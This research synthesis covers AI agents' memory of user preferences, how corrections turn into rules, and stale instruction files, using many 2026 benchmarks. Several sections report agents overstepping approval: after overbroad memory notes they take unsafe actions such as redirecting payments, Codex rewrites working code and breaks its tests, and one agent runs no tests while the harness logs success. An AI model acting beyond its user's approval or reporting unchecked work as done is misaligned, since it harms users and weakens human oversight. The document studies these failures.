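The users in MemPABench never stated their preferences and only reacted to what the agent did, which makes the test harder than following a saved rule. In a separate condition, closer to following a saved rule, the researchers put the correct setting and its definition in the context, and each model chose correctly at least 96% of the time for every user. The harness carried out the choice, for example by holding an action until the user approved it. In a product without that support, an agent could decide to ask for approval and still send an email before getting it.

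The three search systems used each message from the user as the query, which also makes rules about actions harder to recall. If the consultant writes "sort out the Northgate renewal", the agent may decide to email the client ten steps later, when no new message prompts a search. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a second model reads the last eight messages and the saved notes and can insert a reminder before the agent's next step. The experiments measured task completion, so they don't show whether such reminders make an agent ask for permission.

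### Preferences applied where they do not belong

An agent that always has its user's preferences in its context may apply them too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write formal messages for users whose saved preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. The models applied preferences that didn't suit the recipient in 38% (Mistral 7B) to 86% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. In one loan application, a model addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could list every preference when asked, so failed recall doesn't explain these errors.

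How well an agent applies remembered preferences depends in large part on the instructions that come with the memories. When Yoon and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to use only preferences that suited the task, its misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell less, from 41.0% to 21.5%.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. Ordinary users should see far lower rates, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked the error and counted a combination as a failure if any one of three answers showed it.

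Their experiment with search thresholds is more useful for judging a memory system. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut these intrusions from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which the model failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model select the memories gave a better balance, with an intrusion rate of 31% and a failure rate of 27%. A vendor that tightens its search after complaints about irrelevant personal remarks could therefore stop the agent from finding its user's rules.

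A loose search also causes problems. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems return notes even when none is relevant, and that models then give those notes more attention than the question. Adding memory lowered the scores for appropriate answers by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since an assistant with no memories can rarely misuse them.

When an agent applies a standing constraint too broadly, the harm depends on the kind of rule. If it also applies "ask before emailing clients" to colleagues, the consultant has to answer some unnecessary questions. If it applies a work rule such as "send routine messages without asking" to her private life, it may write to her family without approval. In MemPABench cases where a user wanted different treatment at work and at home, the always-loaded file kept the preference but often lost its scope. Agents with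 the file applied one context's setting in the other in 26.9% of cases. They got both settings right in 14.4%, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory.

### What users can learn by inspecting memory

Current products let users see and change at least some of the saved memory. ChatGPT's memory summary can be incomplete, so a rule that is missing from it may still be in use. In Claude Code, users can open the notes and check whether a rule is in the part of the index that loads every session or only in a detailed note that the model may never open.

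Inspecting the saved notes helps most when the assistant misapplies a preference. The user sees the joke in the draft, finds the note that caused it, and deletes the note or narrows its scope. A missed rule is harder to spot, because the email to Dana looks normal and the rule is still in the list. Asking the assistant "what are my rules about emailing clients?" doesn't help either, because the question contains the words the search needs, so the search can find the rule even if it missed it when the assistant wrote the email. InMind's systems did best on questions like that.

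A better check is to make a harmless request that should trigger the rule but doesn't mention it. The consultant could list a made-up client under her own second email address and ask the assistant, in a new session, to send that person a quote. She should repeat the test a few times, then try it with a made-up colleague to see whether the assistant wrongly applies the rule to people who aren't clients.

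If the assistant fails to ask, the first remedy is to move the rule somewhere the assistant always loads, such as an instruction file or ChatGPT's custom instructions. If the rule has to stay in a searched memory, it probably helps to word it like the requests it governs: "Before sending a quote, an invoice or any other email to a client, including Dana at Northgate, ask me." This wording gives the search more to match and identifies Dana as a client, though none of these studies tested rewording a permission rule this way.

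## Does a correction given once carry over to new situations?

A correction can carry over to new situations if it is saved as a rule, and the best systems for turning corrections into rules prevent many repeated mistakes in tests. The hard part is deciding how widely the rule should apply, because a correction describes one mistake and the agent has to work out which other actions the user would object to. Agents that write their own notes often get this wrong, usually by making the rule broader than what the user said.

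### Five rules from one sentence

Suppose a consultant's assistant emails the finance chief of Acme, a client, about a late invoice. The consultant replies, "You should have asked before emailing Acme's finance chief." Her correction fits at least five rules, which differ in what the assistant should do next time.

| Ask before emailing... | Acme's finance chief | Acme's receptionist | Another client's office manager | A supplier's finance chief | A colleague |
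|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person | Ask | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| Anyone at Acme | Ask | Ask | Send | Send | Send |
| Any client | Ask | Ask | Ask | Send | Send |
| Any senior executive | Ask | Send | Send | Ask | Send |
| Anyone at all | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

All five rules fit her complaint about the email, so the correction doesn't show which one she wants. Her earlier silence is also weak evidence. If she said nothing when the assistant emailed Acme's receptionist last week, she may have approved or not noticed. She might also object only to emails about money, or only to emails sent while a contract is under negotiation.

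An agent that applies a correction too narrowly will send another unapproved email, and one that applies it too broadly will ask needless questions. The right scope may also depend on whether the user is dealing with work or private life. In MemPABench, Li and colleagues based the simulated users on television characters, and 18 of the users' 56 preferences differed between the two settings. The characters are fictional, so the proportion is only illustrative, but it shows why a correction at work may be a poor guide to messages to family.

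### From a correction to a later action

One way to make a correction last is to retrain the model on it. *RLVF* (2024) found that existing retraining methods severely overgeneralised the feedback, changing the model's behaviour on unrelated requests. Its own method reduced the problem by also training the model on examples of behaviour that should stay the same.

Another approach leaves the model alone and changes the text it receives. Vahdat and Vaezipoor identify PRELUDE/CIPHER, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, as the closest earlier work to their own. It infers a user's preferences from the edits they make to a draft, then retrieves and combines the relevant preferences for later drafts. The aim is to reduce how much the user has to edit. Newer systems also learn from spoken or typed complaints and work with agents that take actions. They typically go through six steps:

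1. Detect the correction. The system decides whether a message is a correction, an approval or a new request. Words such as "wrong" and "instead" are clues, and a model can judge unclear cases.
2. Write a rule. A model turns the complaint about one event into an instruction, such as "ask before emailing clients".
3. Set the scope. The model works out whom and what the rule covers, and any exceptions.
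4. Store the rule. The system compares it with existing rules and adds, merges or replaces it.
5. Retrieve the rule when a later task calls for it.
6. Apply the rule. The agent still has to obey it.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a system of this kind and test several of its steps separately. They wrote 192 instructions based on behaviours that recurred in real correction logs. Of the 120 that should have become lasting rules, the system saved 113, and in 105 cases two judges agreed that the rule kept the intended behaviour, scope and trigger. The system found 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task in a library of 47 rules and 80.0% in a library of 497. In a further test, agents with suitable rules and a checker satisfied 70.1% of a real user's preferences.

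If those rates applied to the same corrections, the losses at each step would compound, and about 57% of the corrections would lead to the right behaviour later (0.875 × 0.933 × 0.701). This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the rates come from separate tests.

TellOnce saved none of the 48 instructions meant for a single task and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. The consultant's complaint about Acme might well fall into the unclear group. TellOnce would then save no rule, which avoids applying her complaint too broadly but means she has to correct the assistant again. The system has no step for asking her what she meant.

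### Corrections about one company, tested on another

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench to test whether a correction changes what an agent does in a new case. Each of its 71 scenarios starts with a recorded session in which an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. Most of these sessions include corrections from the researchers. The memory system being tested stores what it can from the session, and the agent then gets a request about a different company in a new session. The agent, its tools and its basic instructions stay the same, so only the text from memory varies.

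The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4 scored each output against a list of three to eight criteria, and code checked definite requirements, such as which tools the agent called. An output that failed a code check scored zero. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each system.

| What memory gave the agent | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Facts (Mem0 and Zep) | 12% and 15% |
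| Procedures drawn from past work (AWM and Memp) | 34% and 49% |
| Passages from raw session logs | 55% |
| Passages with notes marking the corrections | 63% |
| Linked records of past sessions | 70% |
| Linked records, plus rules drawn from the agent's own tool errors | 82% |
| Corrections and tool errors rewritten as rules, delivered when relevant | 95% |

The winning system, forge_dc, groups successive corrections of the same behaviour and has a model rewrite them as a direct instruction. The model also identifies the point in the session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. The system adds rules about format to the context before the agent starts. After each tool call, it compares the work so far with the stored trigger points and adds any rules that match. It could therefore add a rule about client email just after the assistant had looked up Acme's contact details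 and before it sent anything. The system adds an average of 159 tokens per request, compared with 1,705 for passages from raw logs.

The overall scores hide large differences between types of scenario. The no-memory column below comes from the results for individual scenarios in the paper, because the paper's summary by type doesn't match them.

| Type of scenario (number) | No memory | Raw logs | forge_dc |
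|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a correction (9) | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Changing a behaviour (7) | 0% | 71% | 86% |
| Applying a rule only under its condition (12) | 0% | 53% | 95% |
| Handling exceptions (3) | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Generalising the right distance (3) | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Keeping a rule within its scope (8) | 50% | 65% | 96% |
| Following the latest version of a rule (9) | 0% | 81% | 97% |
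| Finding a rule among many messages or corrections (10) | 1% | 21% | 100% |
| Learning from the agent's own errors (10) | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Raw logs did nearly as well as forge_dc when the agent only had to recall a simple correction. They did much worse when the correction was buried in a long history or applied only under a condition. Ten scenarios contain lessons that no person stated, which puts systems that learn only from corrections at a disadvantage. Without those ten, forge_dc would score about 96% and raw logs about 62%.

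The results on scope are encouraging but limited. Only three scenarios test how far to generalise a correction. The agent passed one of them without memory and with every memory system, and both Memp and forge_dc scored 100% on all three. Eight scenarios test whether the agent keeps a rule within its scope. It passed four of these without memory, because an agent that has never seen a rule can't apply it too widely. In one of those four, most of the memory systems lowered the agent's score, which was 100% without memory, 40% with raw logs, and zero with each of the three intermediate systems. Of the five systems that Vahdat and Vaezipoor built, only forge_dc avoided this harm, and it scored only 65% in another scope scenario.

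The results also don't show which part of forge_dc matters most. Each version adds to the last, and the final step from 82% to 95% introduced rewritten corrections, trigger points, staged delivery and a way to resolve disagreements between users all at once. Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested one small change separately, adding a sentence of reasoning to each rule. Compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model. They suggest that including a reason sometimes leads a model to treat the rule as not applicable.

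In another test, the agent still had the original conversation in its context for 54 scenarios. Compliance was 69%, and adding forge_dc raised it to 90%. So the agent doesn't reliably apply a correction to a new company, even when it can still read the correction.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the benchmark, the winning system, the scoring criteria and the adapted versions of AWM and Memp, so the 95% figure needs confirmation from another team. Their comparison with factual memory is particularly weak because Zep gave the agent an average of only four tokens per request and Mem0 only 25. The advantage of forge_dc held across six models, with average compliance between 93% and 97%. But the corrections in the paper are about things like which financial measure to use or which tool to call first, so the result may not extend to rules that require the agent to ask before acting.

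### Users with many preferences

Zhou and colleagues come closest to an independent check, and their results are lower. They gathered 142 cases in which one developer had corrected a coding agent, and turned 19 of them into new tasks with 29 preferences to check. Averaged over six models, agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences without any rules, 42.5% with Mem0 and 55.0% with all the rules in the context. Selecting only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). Giving the rules explicit conditions and checking the agent's work against them raised the figure to 70.1%.

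In a larger test, simulated users corrected agents during learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and gave them new tasks without further corrections. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference on every question in ClawArena, a benchmark in which information changes as the agent works. With TellOnce, it did so on 39.2% of questions, compared with 81.5% for the best rival system. On travel planning, violations fell from 56.2% to 12.6%.

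This study also separates the effects that DC-Bench combines. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol all the learned rules as plain text reduced ClawArena violations from 100% to 58.7%. Selecting the relevant rules brought the figure to 55.5%, and checking and revising the work brought it to 39.2%. Most of the reduction came from providing the rules. DC-Bench scores may be higher partly because each scenario starts with an empty memory and tests a narrow set of corrections, whereas the simulated users in this study had several preferences that could apply at once.

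Feedback on writing also seems to transfer well. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, let agents save lessons from a judge's comments in text files. A comment that paragraph two lacked a certain kind of imagery became a general principle to favour such imagery. Over 12 tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 without. But tasks of the same type shared a scoring guide, so a lesson from one was likely to suit the next. The agent also had instructions to generalise and not focus on particular examples. That is sensible advice for learning a writing style, but an agent following it could treat permission for one email as permission for all emails.

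### Notes broader than the correction

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested almost exactly that danger. An agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. A fresh agent then received the note and faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a payment goes. Every task contained a problem the agent would have found by asking or checking first.

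Without memory, agents took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With the notes, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, yet they raised the rate about as much in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. Liang and colleagues designed every task to lie outside what the user had approved, so the rates show how badly notes can mislead an agent but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

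The researchers consider a note too broad if it covers any situation that the original conversation doesn't justify. Suppose skipping the check is right only in the original context and harmful in every other. If the note limits the exception to that context, an agent that follows it does no harm. If the note omits the limit, the agent skips the check everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of later situations that differ from the original.

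A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to the task at hand. More careful note-writing would not solve the whole problem, because unsafe actions still occurred in 10% to 60% of runs when Liang and colleagues gave agents the original transcript instead of a note. The breadth of a note also didn't consistently predict how the agent would behave, so reading the saved text is not a sufficient check.

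Corrections that ask for more caution can also spread too far. In another experiment, users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their errors. Given notes from those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a related effect, in which personal memories biased the details agents put into unrelated tool calls.

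In the consultant's case, one error could lead to the other. If the assistant takes her complaint to cover all email, it will start asking about lunch plans with colleagues. She will probably tell it to stop, and the note it then writes could also stop it from asking about email to clients. No experiment has followed a user through both corrections, but each half of the sequence resembles behaviour that Liang and colleagues observed.

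### Errors that outlive a bad lesson

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction, in which an agent acts on a mistaken lesson, the system saves a record of what the agent did, and a model later draws the same lesson from that record. In the consultant's case, a model could take a month of records of the assistant asking about every email as evidence that she wants to approve every email, even after she has deleted the rule.

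Their evidence for the full cycle is an association between earlier and later lessons, which does not establish that one caused the other. They have stronger evidence that keeping lessons can hurt performance. In one comparison, agents wrote guidance from past records and either discarded it after the task or saved it for reuse. Discarding it raised success rates in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. In the two combinations that used a simulated online shop, the gains were 6.7 and 12.3 points.

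Those agents drew lessons from their own successes and failures, without a user to tell them what had gone wrong. A user's correction is better evidence because it identifies the mistaken action. A standing constraint also has to persist, so an agent can't discard every rule after use. The study still supports keeping the original record, so that a later model can reconsider the lesson.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model judge traced 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 of those cases, and in 41 it was valid but didn't fit the situation. The agent misused a sound lesson in another 45 and overlooked a better one in 28.

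WikiTrace links each lesson to the session it came from and tells the agent to look there when a lesson is unclear or conflicts with another. With these links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons but no links. It failed 9.7% of those tasks when rerun without memory, so many apparent memory failures are ordinary variation between runs. Memory also raised the average score, from 79.5 without it to 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. For user corrections, the equivalent would be to store the consultant's exact sentence about Acme beside whatever rule the assistant derives from it.

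### How often users repeat themselves

Many people complain of having to correct an agent for the same thing again, but few studies have measured how often this happens. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of coding sessions with a visible problem were followed by another problem session in the same project, compared with 33.6% of sessions without a visible problem. Each type of problem also tended to recur. But the researchers did not count repeats of the same correction, and a difficult project or an exacting developer would produce the same pattern.

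*SWE-chat* (2026) sorted coding sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user had a steady goal and corrected the agent's output in detail. This shows that corrections are routine, but it doesn't show whether users have to repeat the same ones.

Zhou and colleagues' data come closer. Their 142 cases came from about two months of one developer's work. They set aside 19 for testing and condensed the other 123 into rules covering the same preferences as a list of 29. So the developer had probably made many of the corrections several times, although the paper gives no count of repeats and one person's habits may be unusual.

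### Asking about scope before saving

The consultant could settle the matter in seconds if the assistant asked her, but models don't reliably ask when they should. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave models a possible memory and a later situation, and had them choose whether to save the memory, use it only once, check an outside source or ask the user. Asking was the right choice in 12 of the 70 test items, for example because the user had requested something "like last time" and several earlier documents fitted. Two Claude models chose to ask in six to nine of the 12, depending on the prompt, and two small open-weight models did so in at most five.

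When the models had to choose a tool instead of naming the right response, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly saved a memory on 14% of all items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10%. With the other prompts, neither exceeded 6%. Both the instructions and the format differed, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a model that can identify an ambiguous memory in a quiz may save it anyway when it has a tool for saving.

Asking users to confirm a rule may not help if the examples are poorly chosen. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) studied a settings screen that confirms a memory rule by showing one use that it allows and one that it blocks. For a typical rule, 36 of the 39 possible pairs included a blocked example that every available rule would have blocked. Such a preview would look reassuring but show users little about the rule they had chosen.

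The same applies to the five readings of the Acme correction. If the assistant says, "I'll ask before emailing Acme's finance chief, but not before emailing your colleagues," the consultant's agreement rules out only the broadest reading. Asking separately about Acme's receptionist, another client's office manager, and a supplier's finance chief would identify the right reading, because each reading in the table gives a different set of answers. Two yes-or-no questions would not always be enough, because they have only four possible sets of answers.

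Tonni and Shahid also ran a pilot with 20 of their classmates and friends. Each person chose a rule about how an assistant could use a past purchase, saw an uninformative preview, and predicted what the rule would do in two new cases. Ten people were wrong or unsure about at least one case. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, while nine of the other ten did. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a better preview would have helped.

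There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent asks about scope, saves the answer and is then tested in new situations. Until products do this well, users can include the boundary cases in the correction: "From now on, ask before emailing anyone at a client company, whatever their job. Suppliers and colleagues are fine." That wording answers all three questions and makes clear that the rule should last. The consultant should then check that the saved note kept both the limit and the exceptions, and test the assistant with a harmless email to a different client.

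## How do standing constraints go stale, and why are they rarely removed?

A standing constraint goes stale when the facts behind it change, when the user's wishes change, or when a newer model no longer makes the mistake that prompted it. Few people remove stale rules, because the rules seldom cause visible errors and deleting one safely means knowing why somebody added it. Agents don't solve the problem either, because they tend to follow outdated text even when they notice it conflicts with what they see.

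### Three kinds of stale rule

| What changed | Example | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The team renames its main branch "trunk", so "never push to main" no longer protects anything | Nothing, until an agent pushes to trunk |
| The user's wishes | The consultant now trusts her assistant with routine client email, but "ask before emailing clients" is still in the file | Needless questions |
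| The model | A ban on a certain punctuation mark stays in the file after the agent has stopped using the mark | Nothing |

Each kind of stale constraint takes different evidence to identify. Anyone can find an outdated fact by comparing the file with the project, but only the user knows whether their wishes have changed. To learn whether a rule is still necessary with a newer model, someone has to remove it and see how the model behaves.

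When a rule filters things out without asking the user, the user can go months without noticing that it no longer matches what they want. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool in 2025 to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful writing on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies, and the tool left all of it out. The only symptom was missing papers, and when colleagues kept emailing them, Illingworth took it as a sign of being well connected.

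The tool followed its instruction perfectly, so a compliance rate would have shown no problem. Illingworth adds that asking the tool to state its rules would not have exposed the line. A better test for a filter is probably to check whether the tool finds a few items the user would want, such as the papers colleagues had sent.

Outdated facts in instruction files are easier to count than outdated constraints. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 356 public repositories in which a checker flagged references to code that no longer existed in 23.0% of the projects' instruction files. They also cite a study of 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first version. Even well-kept projects can have outdated instructions. After the web platform Supabase moved its dashboard to version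 19 of a software library, one of its files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

Developers can edit an instruction file without rereading it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from active projects. After the lines became wrong, developers edited the files 2, 4 and 13 times and left the lines in place each time.

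### Why old rules stay

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over the file's life. A minority of fast-growing files pulls that average up. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories with several versions ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

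About two-thirds of instruction losses (67.2%) happened in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Only 40,355 instructions, 16% of the total, were removed in smaller edits that could reflect a judgement about the particular rule.

Chakrabarti found that rules become less likely to be deleted as they age, the opposite of what we would expect if people deleted rules because they had gone stale. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule exists. They then can't judge whether it is still needed, so they leave it alone, because deleting it might bring back an old problem and keeping it seems harmless.

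The model behind this explanation has one main equation. If a rule has survived a commits to its file, its chance of deletion at the next one is

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

The chance that a rule is deleted at age a, measured in commits, is s·e^(−ba), where s is the chance that the rule is unneeded and e^(−ba) is the chance that somebody still knows the reason for it. Chakrabarti estimated s at 0.072 and b at 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222), from 5.8% at age 1 to 3.0% at age 4 and 0.8% at age 10.

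Because this chance keeps shrinking, 74.5% of rules would never be deleted, going by Chakrabarti's figures. The share that survives is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) and so on, and the later terms are so close to 1 that the product settles at 0.745. A file that kept gaining rules at a steady rate would therefore grow without limit. If people instead deleted a constant 3% of the remaining rules at every commit, about 5% of an original set would be left after 100 commits, and eventually none.

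The 74.5% figure excludes mass rewrites, which remove many of those rules in practice, and it extrapolates from short histories. The deletion rate halves every 3.1 commits, which Chakrabarti interprets as the half-life of the developers' memory, but nobody measured what they remembered.

A simpler explanation is that people delete bad rules soon after adding them, and the rules left over are worth keeping. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea. It fitted the data far worse than the forgetting theory under one statistical method (−0.48 against 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the two were fairly close under another (0.54 against 0.66), so the simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as others deleted them. This is consistent with the forgetting theory, but people might just hesitate to delete a colleague's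 rule.

Testing old rules one at a time can mislead, because rules can overlap. Suppose a file contains both "never push to main" and "open a pull request for every change". Removing either one may change nothing, since the other still keeps the agent from pushing to main, but removing both may let it push. To rule out every such overlap, a user would have to test every combination of rules. The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Nobody needs to test them all, but finding that one rule can be deleted safely doesn't show that several can.

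### Recording why a rule exists

If people keep unneeded rules because the reasons for them have been lost, writing the reasons down should help people remove them. Chakrabarti tested this with simulated tasks in which one model wrote short texts and another maintained the writer's instructions. The maintainer did not know the real requirements. After each round it got only vague complaints, such as that the word count was off, and it could add or delete instructions. In one version it also attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted the instruction and what would show it was mistaken. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the writer never saw them.

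After 51 rounds, files without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the reference set, compared with 1.4% for files with comments. Both versions satisfied 44.0% of the hidden requirements.

The difference is large, but the setting is very different from a real instruction file. Each reference set had only two or three instructions, so the surplus was a few lines. The writer satisfied 85.6% of the requirements when it had the reference instructions, and by that standard neither group of maintainers had learned the tasks well. Each round began with a new maintainer that remembered nothing, whereas a person forgets gradually. The requirements never changed, so the experiment shows that comments prevent surplus rules but doesn't test whether they help anyone spot a rule that is no longer right. Feedback also arrived every round, while an instruction like "ask before emailing clients" may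 go weeks without a test.

A shorter version of the experiment shows that file size alone is a poor goal. Maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks kept their files just as small as those that read comments from their own tasks. But they satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements, evidently because they had deleted some useful rules.

Chakrabarti also tried the idea on 11 real instruction files that their projects had later rewritten. One model reconstructed the reasons for the rules from each project's history, and another used those reasons to prune the original file. Two judges assessed how well agents followed the projects' instructions with each version.

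| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain over the projects' own rewrites. The gain over leaving the file unchanged was 2.1 points. Pruning without reasons did harm, whether the project or a model did it, and this may be the more useful result.

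Only 0.9% of the instructions in the public repositories contained a phrase that signals a reason, such as "because" or "so that". After adjusting for size and age, files that had ever contained such a phrase were 33% less likely to go through a mass rewrite, but this may be because careful teams are better at both giving reasons and maintaining their files.

### Whether agents notice that a rule is out of date

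An agent has access to both the rule and the current state of the project, so it may be able to notice when they conflict. Xu and Wu tested this with 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as how a program should report its progress, and the existing code followed another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the mismatch in all but one of its 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those 79 runs went with the file, so failing to notice the conflict doesn't explain its behavior. Codex seldom mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

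Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to list every inconsistency in their final reply. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of choices, never rewrote existing code, and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

The researchers attribute the original behaviour to training. The harness presents the file as an instruction and code as tool output, and vendors train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hidden text in a web page can't redirect them. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because adding an instruction would probably change the agents' choices under almost any explanation.

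It's also unclear that the agents were wrong to follow the file, since they weren't told whether the file or the existing code was older. When a team writes a new rule to end an old habit, the rule contradicts most of its existing code, and an agent should follow the rule. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, the agent would copy the old habit.

For standing constraints, the sentence helps only with lines that describe the project. Xu and Wu distinguish a description, such as which convention the code uses, from a rule, such as running the tests before committing. An agent can check a description against the code, but it can't conclude from current practice that a rule has lapsed. If the project's history shows three colleagues pushing straight to main, they may have permission that the agent lacks, or they may be breaking the rule. The part of the sentence about reporting is safer to apply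 more widely, because the agent tells the user about the mismatch and lets the user decide.

Without such a request, agents rarely help maintain the file. Mehtiyev and colleagues had two Claude models fix bugs in the three projects with outdated lines, in 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the bug anyway, so the problem didn't show up in the task score. Agents used an outdated location in 133 runs overall and mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in 21 of them. No agent suggested correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any run, although nobody had asked them to.

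The test command shows how an agent can follow a stale rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after the fix ran no tests, yet the harness recorded the command as a success. If a user had written "always run this command before committing", an agent that stopped there would have obeyed the rule without testing the fix.

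### Memories that an event makes obsolete

The problem is harder with agent memory, because people seldom say that an old statement no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which the user only implies a change. In one, the user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting cycling, even though the second remark doesn't contradict the first.

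Each scenario had three questions, and the models had to find the relevant remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model tested, and for CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory system. The first figure in each pair covers cases where both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. The second covers cases where a change to one fact has knock-on effects on another, as with the broken leg.

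| Type of question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
| Assumes the old fact | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | Suggest a commute for this week | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Most of the existing memory systems averaged less than 10%, though they ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The gap between the first two rows matters most for users, because a model that can identify a memory as outdated may still comply with a request that assumes the memory is current.

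Storing a new fact doesn't retire the old one. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, found the old memory in 60.5% of cases while saving the new one, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. In CUPMEM, a model explicitly classifies each memory affected by new information as active, historical, replaced or uncertain. That raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, although CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the everyday requests in the last row.

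The scenarios concern facts about people, not rules, and vendors have since released stronger models. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, the assistant is expected to conclude from a scorpion in the user's boot that the user has left Portland, but the user might only be on holiday.

Wrongly inferring from hints that a standing constraint has ended does more harm than failing to notice that one no longer applies. If the consultant mentions that Dana from Northgate is joining the consultant's firm, Dana stops being a client, and an assistant that misses this asks one needless question. But if the consultant approves five client emails in a row without changes, and the assistant infers that she no longer wants to see them, the sixth goes out without her approval. An assistant can reasonably update facts about the world from hints, but it should ask before it drops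 a limit on its own authority.

Leaving outdated entries in place can be worse than having no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Asking a model to look for stale text

Agents do better when finding stale text is the task. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a model audit a personal repository of job applications and deadlines each month by comparing the documentation with the files and their history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this audit on 47 statements known to be stale. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of them on average, and three runs together found 63.8%. Nine runs across three models all missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of each run's findings were correct.

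The true share is probably lower, because 22 of the 47 statements came from an earlier audit by a model and are by definition the kind that models can find. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 contradictions between two current files, but just two of the five statements that only the project's history could expose. An audit is therefore a good way to find a renamed branch but a poor way to find a change in what the user wants, since no file records it.

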